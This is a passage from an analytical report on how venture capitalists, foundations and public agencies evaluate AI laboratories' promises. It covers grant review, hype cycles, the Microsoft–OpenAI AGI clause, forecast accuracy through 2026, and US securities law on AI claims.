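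Thinking in terms of a portfolio also makes catastrophic risk easy to overlook. A fund reduces its own risk by backing ten laboratories instead of one, because it can lose only its stake in each, but each additional laboratory may increase the danger to everyone else. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. A laboratory could cause a catastrophe even if it fails commercially.

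Suppliers and governments have advantages over most venture funds in judging a laboratory's claims. Nvidia has the expertise to question a laboratory's technical plans, though stricter questioning might reduce its chip orders. The British government has an AI Security Institute that tests advanced models, so its investment fund could consult the institute before buying shares. A government also has to consider citizens who own no part of the company.

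Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied the internal memoranda in which venture capitalists explained why they invested. If researchers could read similar memoranda about AI laboratories, they could see whether investors had considered a catastrophe, what probability they gave it and whether it changed the terms of the deal.

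## How philanthropic and public grantmakers judge promises

Venture capitalists seldom publish their reasons for backing an AI laboratory, but in March 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project explained why it had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

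A grantmaker gets no share of the profits if a promise comes true. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it could hope only that AI would turn out safer. An investor who put the same amount into OpenAI's new for-profit arm two years later could hope for as much as $3 billion, because returns were capped at 100 times the investment. Grantmakers can therefore back work that nobody can sell, but they lack the feedback investors get when they are wrong. A venture firm with poor returns will struggle to raise its next fund, whereas a foundation that misjudges a grant keeps the rest of its endowment. Public agencies answer to legislators, who can more easily check whether an agency followed its procedures than whether it chose the right projects.

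### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation proposed giving it $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

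The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. This argument makes sense only to someone who already partly believes OpenAI's promise, because a donor who thought OpenAI would never build anything dangerous would have had no reason to pay for influence over it.

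Open Philanthropy stated reservations about OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might reduce the danger or might make accidents and misuse harder to prevent. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. But in making its case for the grant, the foundation did not address whether $30 million might help OpenAI build dangerous AI sooner. It said that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership.

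### Was it a good grant?

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the seat's low price was a bad sign. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced, so OpenAI presumably wanted something other than money. Hoffman thought it was getting an endorsement from a foundation known for worrying about AI, and that later donors might mistake this endorsement for a consensus that OpenAI was safe.

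A reader replied that the $1 billion was only a pledge. This was a good objection, since a fully paid $30 million would be nearly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI eventually received. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the danger. Defenders of the grant have since argued that OpenAI would otherwise have turned to investors sooner, in which case the donation hardly changed the pace of its research.

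Karnofsky defended the decision in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He described his job as finding ten things to try and having nine "fail embarrassingly" in case the tenth makes up for them. Venture capitalists reason the same way, but they can lose only what they invested. If one of Karnofsky's nine failures made a catastrophe more likely, that harm could cancel out the benefit of the one success.

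The board seat gave its holder real power for a while. Karnofsky gave it up in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned after staff threatened to leave and investors objected, and Toner lost her seat. The board's power to dismiss a chief executive was limited because it couldn't make employees stay or investors keep funding the company.

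By July 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he had become less positive about unusual governance structures and thought any given piece of AI work was barely more likely than not to improve the very long-run future. He also told listeners to take his family's large stake in Anthropic into account.

Nearly even odds are a serious problem when the stakes are enormous, because no grantmaker can estimate the odds closely enough to know whether a grant does good or harm on average. Suppose a $30 million grant has a 51% chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by one point. On average, it cuts the risk by 0.02 points. With 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 million expected lives saved, at less than $20 each. If the chances are reversed,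 the grant leads to 1.6 million expected deaths.

### Donors who bought shares

Anthropic also began with money from people who worried about AI, but it sold them shares. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had promised to give away most of his wealth, led a $580 million round the next year. His exchange, FTX, then collapsed, and a court convicted him of fraud. FTX's administrators sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors, so none of the gain went to the causes he had talked about.

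Donors who own shares can use the market to check their judgement about whether a company is making money, but not about whether it is making AI safer. They can spend their gains on safety research, as Tallinn does, but those gains also give them a reason to think well of the company.

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has become a grantmaker. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to reducing the risks of AI. Much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it can spend more on reducing those risks when the company's value rises.

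### A public programme's criteria

Public funders usually have to say in advance how they will choose projects. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In its calls for proposals, ARIA asks whether a project is worth attempting, differs from what others would fund and has a well-defined plan. It also asks whether the team is motivated, will handle ethical and legal risks responsibly and will benefit the UK.

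Outside experts comment on the proposals, but a programme director makes the selection, and ARIA expects good proposals to be much stronger on some criteria than on others. A director can therefore back an unusual idea that a committee would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites evidence from ARPA-E, an American energy agency that also relies on programme directors. Its directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, without a significant drop in short-term performance. But an exciting promise can also make up for a weak answer about risk. ARIA's criteria don't include the probability of a catastrophe.

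### Do promotional words win grants?

Most applicants depend on a written proposal because they can't offer a funder a board seat. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) analysed the abstracts of 901,717 projects that the US National Institutes of Health had funded between 1985 and 2020. It identified 139 adjectives, such as "groundbreaking" and "transformative", that a writer could usually delete or replace with a neutral word without losing information. The share of abstracts with at least one of these words rose from 72% to 97%. The data included no rejected applications, so the study couldn't show whether the words had helped applicants win grants.

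In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied both funded and rejected proposals. Their data covered 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and, from one university, 2,649 to the NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation. In the Danish data, a rise of one percentage point in the share of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after accounting for factors such as the applicant's age and record. A proposal with the typical 1% had an estimated 14.8% chance of success, so one with 2% would have a chance of about 20%.

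However, few applicants differ by that much. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied biomedical proposals to two of the same funders. At the Danish foundation, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded proposals and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a proposal of average length.

The correlation may arise because promotional words impress reviewers, or because researchers with better ideas describe them more confidently. Findings by Peng and colleagues favour the second explanation. Proposals with more promotional words also tended to be more novel, meaning that their references combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. Among funded proposals, those with more promotional words led to papers in more highly cited journals. The word list also includes "first", "rigorous" and "reproducible",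 which can be plain descriptions of a good project.

But proposals with higher novelty scores were no more likely to win funding, so a preference for this kind of novelty can't explain why promotional proposals did better. The link with later papers is also ambiguous, because someone who is good at selling a proposal may be good at selling papers to journals. Another study's main finding is its title, *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*.

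Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, and software rated most of the altered proposals as less positive, but no reviewer read them. To separate the two explanations, a funder could randomly give some reviewers the original proposal and others the neutral one, and compare their scores. Most of these applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed, so a new trial would also have to allow for AI-written proposals.

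### How far reviewers agree

Even without hype, two reviewers often judge the same proposal differently. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications and did not agree about their quality. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers were consistent but differed in how much they lowered a score for each weakness.

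In Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement but did not bring different panels closer to each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. A panel's unanimity is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is good.

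This was a hard test because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. Reviewers recognise bad proposals more easily than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and greater expertise made no difference.

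*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate reliability, between 0.50 and 0.65, in 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. Earlier studies of single reviewers suggest that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement, because stable personal habits explained only 3.1% of the variation in it.

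Those reviewers were mostly judging ordinary research projects. A reviewer of an AGI project would also have to judge benefits that may be decades away, with no completed project for comparison, so agreement might well be lower. High agreement wouldn't necessarily mean the reviewers were right, because they could all be making the same mistake. Averaging nine reviewers' scores cuts the typical error to a third if their mistakes are independent, but it doesn't remove an error they all share, such as wrongly believing that AGI is close. Open Philanthropy had this problem in 2017, when two of the advisers it could consult about OpenAI worked there.

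Funders also have little evidence that high scores lead to better research. Wang cites a study of 6,873 American heart, lung and blood research grants. If one grant had produced a very highly cited paper and another hadn't, reviewers would have ranked the first one higher 52% of the time, barely better than chance. However, the study covered only funded projects, so reviewers may have done better at weeding out poor proposals.

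### Paying in stages

Grantmakers can pay in stages, as venture capitalists do. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews of its OpenAI grant and a fuller review after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab and whether the two organizations' views on risk still matched. But it didn't say which answers would make it stop paying.

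A donor's threat to stop funding a laboratory also weakens as the laboratory finds other backers. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in July 2019 was a hundred times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment. A small donor therefore has to write its safety conditions into the first agreement, while the laboratory still needs the money.

Frequent tests of progress can also do harm. According to Wang, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional research comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. A funder could give researchers years to show that an idea works but still require them to meet safety conditions before each payment.

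### Scoring danger separately

Suppose reviewers score a project's benefits and its safety out of ten and add the two numbers. A project with 10 for benefits and 2 for safety beats one with 6 and 5, so an applicant can make up for poor safety by promising larger benefits. If a project must score at least 5 for safety to qualify, the first project is rejected however large its promised benefits are.

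Separate reviewers should score safety, ideally before they read about the benefits, because reading about benefits lowered people's estimates of risk in the experiments on nuclear power and other technologies. These reviewers would still need to know what the system could do, since the same abilities that let an AI cure diseases might make it dangerous. The evidence for this remedy comes more from those experiments than from any trial in a grant panel. Wang cites research showing that panels weight criteria unevenly, and without stating the weights, when they combine separate scores. This is a reason to set a firm minimum safety score instead of trusting reviewers to balance safety against the other criteria.

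### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest, or only among those near the cut-off. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced one in 2013, and several European funders have followed. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* identifies fairness as the funders' strongest motive. Applicants in New Zealand favoured randomisation by roughly two to one, according to Wang. But *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels rarely used the option, drawing lots for only 8 of 134 applications.

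A lottery limits the reward for polished writing, because better wording can't improve a proposal's chances once it is in the draw. But a lottery can also pass over a clearly stronger proposal, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. A single reviewer can still influence the result, too. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

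Wang compared a lottery with other ways of rescuing rejected work, using 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had turned down. One alternative was the "golden ticket", which lets a single enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel. Wang approximated it by choosing papers with one unusually high score, and these later attracted about as many citations as papers drawn at random. Choosing papers with the best average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points. Average scores are therefore useful even for judging rejected work, but one reviewer's enthusiasm is a poor sign of merit. However, citations are a crude measure, and reviewers with only one ticket might use it more carefully than they give high scores.

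Lotteries suit a funder with hundreds of similar applicants. They wouldn't have helped Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met its requirements. But dozens of neolabs are now looking for money, and a public funder could screen them for safety and draw lots among the plausible ones. Because the draw would be random, researchers could later compare winners with losers to find out what the funding had achieved.

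### Forecasts that come due

Grantmakers have no market returns to show whether their judgments were right, but they can partly make up for this by publishing probabilities and checking them later. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked its staff for numerical predictions about their grants. In 2022 it published a check of several hundred that had come due, and found that the probabilities were about right overall. However, such predictions are mostly about what a grantee will do in the next few years, and nobody can check in that time whether a grant has reduced the risk of extinction.

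A grantmaker can use short-term forecasts to test how well it understands the organisation it is backing. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have published the probability that OpenAI would start taking investors' money within three years. OpenAI did so after two years, so a forecast of 5% would have given the foundation good reason to doubt its other judgements about OpenAI before the three-year grant ended.

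## What happens when promises fall due

Most promises about technology fall due after the people who made them have spent the money. If the technology has not appeared by then, backers have to decide whether it is delayed or has failed. The best-known guide to that decision is Gartner's hype cycle, in which disappointment is a stage on the way to success.

### What usually follows the excitement

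Few technologies go through the whole hype cycle of peak, disappointment and recovery. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for this pattern and found inconsistencies. They suggested looking for such patterns within older models of how technologies mature, not necessarily keeping Gartner's chart. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany went through every chart of emerging technologies that Gartner published from 2000 to 2016. He concludes, in a passage that appears in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle and that faulty memory makes people think it does.

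Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle* describes another test, in which *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass from excitement through despondency to wide use. The magazine also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. A founder who tells investors to be patient because the technology is "in the trough" is therefore asking them to expect a recovery that is less likely than not. These tests are rough, since a technology can vanish from Gartner's charts when the firm renames a category.

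*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined three cases: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, in which some materials carry current without resistance at temperatures that are very cold but unusually high for the effect. The patterns varied a lot. A field's ability to survive disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels fitted together, from single projects to the technology's place in society. Gene therapy shows why this might matter. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in an American trial, which badly damaged confidence in current work. But the broader hope of correcting faulty genes survived, and in 2017 US regulators approved their first gene therapy for an inherited disease.

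Hype that ends badly can still get something built. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde found that excitement about hydrogen and fuel cells set off a real innovation race, along with a competition to express the highest expectations. Firms that had been waiting for one another to move began to invest.

Investors lose most when disappointment follows a bubble, but not every new technology produces one. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared 58 innovations. Their sample included technologies that became important without a bubble, whereas most histories of bubbles start with a crash and work backwards. Aeroplanes, transistors and broadcast radio produced bubbles, while lasers, FM radio and the refrigerant Freon did not.

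Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to four conditions: investors are uncertain how the technology will make money, they can buy "pure plays" (companies whose fortunes depend on that technology alone), many of them are novices, and a compelling story ties the technology to a grand future. Freon came from a joint venture between General Motors and DuPont, so enthusiasts could invest in it only by buying shares in large companies for which it was a tiny part of the business.

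AI now meets these conditions better than it did a few years ago. Anthropic's listing let individual investors buy shares in a very large company focused solely on AI. But nobody can use the conditions to predict whether or when prices will fall. Estimates of how often bubbles occur also depend on how researchers define a bubble. Alina Sorescu and colleagues, in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), studied the share prices of the firms that introduced 51 major innovations and found bubbles in 73% of cases. A bubble doesn't show that the technology was a mistake, either. People still travel by plane, although investors in the aviation shares of the late 1920s lost heavily.

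### Repairing a missed promise

A founder who misses a target loses some credibility just when the company may need more money. In a 2014 theoretical article, Raghu Garud, Henri Schildt and Theresa Lant argued that entrepreneurs win support for a new venture by telling stories about its future that hide how uncertain that future is. The venture will probably depart from the plan, and the more vivid the original story was, the greater the disappointment. The entrepreneur then has to regain legitimacy by telling a revised story. Later work, including a 2025 study by Christian Hampel and Elena Dalpiaz, has examined how promise-makers try to do this by adjusting their account, supplying new evidence or describing a different route to the goal.

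When a promised date passes, the simplest response is to set a new one. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and he went on promising self-driving cars for later years. Backers can use the changing dates to estimate how long a project will really take. If a founder says in 2020 that success is five years away, and in 2024 that it is four years away, four years of work have brought the goal one year closer, and at that rate reaching it will take another sixteen years.

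People who make a promise can also replace it with a more modest one, as AI researchers did after their first boom. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that no part of AI had produced the impact its promoters promised, and public funding for the field shrank. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, the next wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, focused more on commercially useful "expert systems" than on human-level machines. He also found that later accounts tend to exaggerate how wild the early predictions were.

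An honest researcher ought to revise a promise after learning something that bears on it. One way to judge a revised promise is by what the promise-maker gave up. The researchers who turned to expert systems gave up the claim to general intelligence, and customers could soon find out whether the narrower systems worked. A founder gives up nothing by postponing the date and promising a larger benefit at the same time.

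### A contract that had to define AGI

A third repair is to redefine what was promised. Microsoft and OpenAI had to settle in writing what counted as AGI, because for years their contract gave Microsoft a licence only to technology that fell short of it. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it didn't specify which work, how to measure performance or what share counts as "most".

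Willison, a software developer who has traced the clause's history, remarks that a contract needs something more concrete. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023, which tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming humans. OpenAI didn't then expect an annual profit before 2029.

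Profit was easier to measure than the charter's criterion, but it was a poor indicator of whether a machine could think as well as people do. The test also required only "the ability" to generate $100 billion in profit, which a system might have long before it generated any, so OpenAI could in principle have claimed success based on a forecast.

The two companies had reasons to interpret the definition of AGI differently. OpenAI could escape obligations by declaring AGI early, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried it might do so. The companies' October 2025 deal therefore required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Microsoft also secured access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models that reached AGI, so it no longer risked losing access when OpenAI succeeded.

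A declaration of AGI would still have affected how much OpenAI paid Microsoft. When OpenAI announced the terms, it said it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though the payments would be spread over a longer period. Press reports had put Microsoft's share at about 20%. At that rate, if OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, each year without a verdict would have added roughly $10 billion to what it owed. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give a standard for them to apply. The companies had agreed on who would decide, which is often all that parties can put in a contract when they can't define what is being decided.

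They never used the panel. The AGI clause ended in April 2026, according to Willison's history. In July, Malik reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) that Microsoft was giving up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He closed the briefing introducing the model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. Brockman may well be right by some definitions. A year earlier, a formal declaration from OpenAI could have changed Microsoft's rights. But the two companies, with billions of dollars at stake, had tried to settle what counted as AGI with a description, a sum of money and a panel, and then stopped making anything depend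 on the answer. So by September a declaration no longer affected Microsoft's rights, and nobody had to check it.

### Did AI leaders promise too much?

This history supports Belsunces Gonçalves's view that AGI promises are nearly impossible to verify in the present, a condition he calls deep hype. However, people who promise AGI have also made smaller predictions whose dates have passed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb was that an event they expected within six months would arrive in six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario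 that many readers thought extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) applies a stricter standard to some of the same people and gets a different result. It counts a prediction as a miss if it hasn't come true by its date. By early September it had settled five of its 11 forecasts. The only hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

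Both verdicts can be fair, as with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. The Ledger also marks this one as a miss for 2025. It was too early, and it was unclear whose code he meant. But by October 2026, Mirendil's agents had written more than 99% of the code for one of its models, and Anthropic was telling investors that Claude wrote a large and growing share of the company's code. Five predictions, chosen because they were prominent, are also far too few to give a reliable success rate.

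A one-year delay can ruin a laboratory, even if it would eventually have delivered what it promised. Suppose a company has enough cash for a year and promises a result in six months. If the result takes 18 months, the company runs out of money six months before the result arrives. Investors who follow Todd's rule should therefore ask whether the company's cash would last through a delay of that length.

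Todd's findings may overstate how far promise-makers in general can be trusted. The leaders whose predictions people remember mostly run laboratories that succeeded, and a founder whose method failed in 2025 is unlikely to be among them. Todd also covers a period in which progress was unusually fast. Over a shorter period, ordinary forecasters did quite well. Epoch AI, a research group, checked a survey of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was close to the actual result on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The clear exception was a cybersecurity test, on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

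These scores all concern intermediate steps, so they don't refute Belsunces Gonçalves. Saturating every benchmark would not settle whether a model is AGI, and none of the benchmarks measures the transformation of civilisation that founders describe. The scores do show that backers can get checkable promises by asking for dated predictions about particular abilities.

### Four promises that can come apart

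Companies pitching AGI usually promise that the technology will work, that customers will pay for it, that society will benefit and that they will keep it safe. A company can keep any of these promises and break the others.

Promises about capability have the best record. In a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which a foundation offered $1 million each, although formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and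 they reached 94% by September. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the mathematical results, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". A backer who dismissed every bold claim about capability as hype would have done badly in this period.

Revenue has also beaten most forecasts, but it is hard to measure. In September 2026 news organisations widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales projected over a year, was $70 billion. In October the Financial Times saw documents for OpenAI's backers that put it close to $50 billion at the end of September (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*). Shares in AI companies fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

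Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the $20 billion gap to how OpenAI accounts for sales through partners. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain similar sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, because the correct one depends on who controls the relationship with the customer. OpenAI used Anthropic's method in its figures for investors because they wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis. If the difference in method explains the whole gap, partners were keeping about $20 billion a year of what customers paid for OpenAI's technology.

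The two methods give the same profit, but investors often value a fast-growing company at a multiple of its revenue. At 20 times revenue, $70 billion implies a valuation of $1.4 trillion and $50 billion implies $1 trillion, so a careless reader could overvalue the company by $400 billion. Whether anybody misled investors depends on what explanation they received with the number. Mills describes a comparison that investors had asked for, while Hürriyet Daily News writes that revenue was lower than they "had been led to believe". At the end of November, the revenue figure was still about $50 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

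The correction also makes revenue forecasts harder to score. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd puts them at $100 billion by July, though that total may combine figures that treat partner sales differently. The forecasts were probably still too low, since Anthropic alone reported $17.0 billion for the third quarter, but how far off they were depends partly on accounting. High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. Anthropic had reportedly told investors of an operating profit in the second quarter, a figure that left out the cost of paying staff in shares. It then reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third.

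The promised benefits to society have barely begun to fall due. Todd finds no large effects on economic output or employment so far, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters predicted but far from a transformed economy. New mathematics is a benefit, though few people outside universities will have noticed it yet.

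Benefits normally lag behind inventions, because firms have to reorganise their work and doctors have to run trials. This delay makes promises about AI difficult to judge for now, and some founders have also left open when the waiting period starts. Amodei's forecast of rapid biological progress begins only once "powerful AI" exists, so if he and his critics disagree about when that happened, they will also disagree about when the cures are due.

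The promise of safety is the hardest to check, because a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence. Suppose a company believes its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a critic puts it at 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the company is right and 95.1% if the critic is right. After five such years, the company can say that events went as it predicted, but an observer who started out undecided between the two estimates should remain almost as undecided.

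Outsiders can more usefully check whether a company did what it said it would do to reduce the danger. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received anything like that amount. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025 and publish the results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a planned further agreement between them to probe each other's systems collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan blames a structural problem that no voluntary safety agreement can overcome. That is too sweeping, since the same two companies had tested each other's models the year before, but it is a fair warning against relying on goodwill. OpenAI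 did, however, hold back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model failed to meet the company's standards.

In late 2026, an investor could therefore see promises that AI companies had kept, while a citizen who cared mainly about safety could see several that they had not. When a company keeps one promise, people also tend to find its other promises more credible. A laboratory that correctly predicted its models' progress in mathematics has shown that it understands how fast they improve, which is some reason to take its warnings seriously, but it hasn't shown that it can control the models.

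### What American law punishes

An investor who loses money on a broken promise may be able to sue, but American securities law imposes liability for false statements about the present much more readily than for failed predictions. Investors can generally recover only for a material misstatement, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably have considered important. Courts treat vague praise, such as a claim to be building the most exciting company in the world, as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on. To win a fraud claim, an investor must usually also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

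In 1995 Congress gave forecasts further protection by creating a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It shields a company from private lawsuits if the company labels a forecast as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, an investor who sues must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour covers only companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it excludes initial public offerings. It doesn't stop the SEC from bringing a case.

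| Statement | How American law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "AI will transform the world" | Puffery |
| A listed company forecasts $100 billion in revenue, with specific warnings | The safe harbour protects it in private lawsuits |
| A company makes the same forecast in its first prospectus | No safe harbour, though a court may still take the warnings into account |
| "Our software does this without human help", when people do the work | A false statement of present fact, and fraud if the speaker knew |

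Anthropic therefore had good reason to be careful with forecasts in its prospectus. Now that it is listed, it can make the same forecasts with more legal protection. Neolabs pitching to venture capitalists are outside the safe harbour too, since they don't report to the SEC, but their investors have usually negotiated in private and may prefer to settle quietly rather than sue.

The cases that authorities have brought over exaggerated AI claims have involved simpler lies than a false promise of AGI. In March 2024 the SEC announced a settlement with Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser that had told clients it used machine learning to turn their personal data into better investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such system. The company paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

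Nate, a shopping app founded by Albert Saniger, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on any website without human help, and raised more than $40 million. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil suit. They alleged that workers in the Philippines were completing the orders by hand and that the true automation rate was effectively zero. If Saniger contests the criminal charges, prosecutors have to prove them to a jury.

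Both cases depended on whether a system existed and did what its maker said, which a court could examine. A court would have far more trouble judging a founder's claim to investors in 2026 that superintelligence was within reach. Brockman's statement that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI would be harder still to judge, because it is an opinion about a word with no agreed meaning. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's prospectus, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts about its basis whose omission makes it misleading. A plaintiff might have a claim if OpenAI's own tests contradicted Brockman, but not just because other people define AGI differently.

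The law thus gives founders a reason to prefer distant, general promises. "Our model completes 80% of these tasks" exposes a company to a lawsuit if the true figure is 40%, whereas "we will solve intelligence" carries almost no legal risk. Congress had good reason to protect forecasts, since companies that feared a lawsuit over every missed target would tell investors less about their plans. But investors who want something they can enforce in court have to ask for statements about what the technology does today. Even then, investors seldom sue unless they have lost money. If a false claim helps a laboratory raise enough to build what it said it had, and the shares go up, the claim may never reach a judge.

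## What changes when AI writes and reads the pitch

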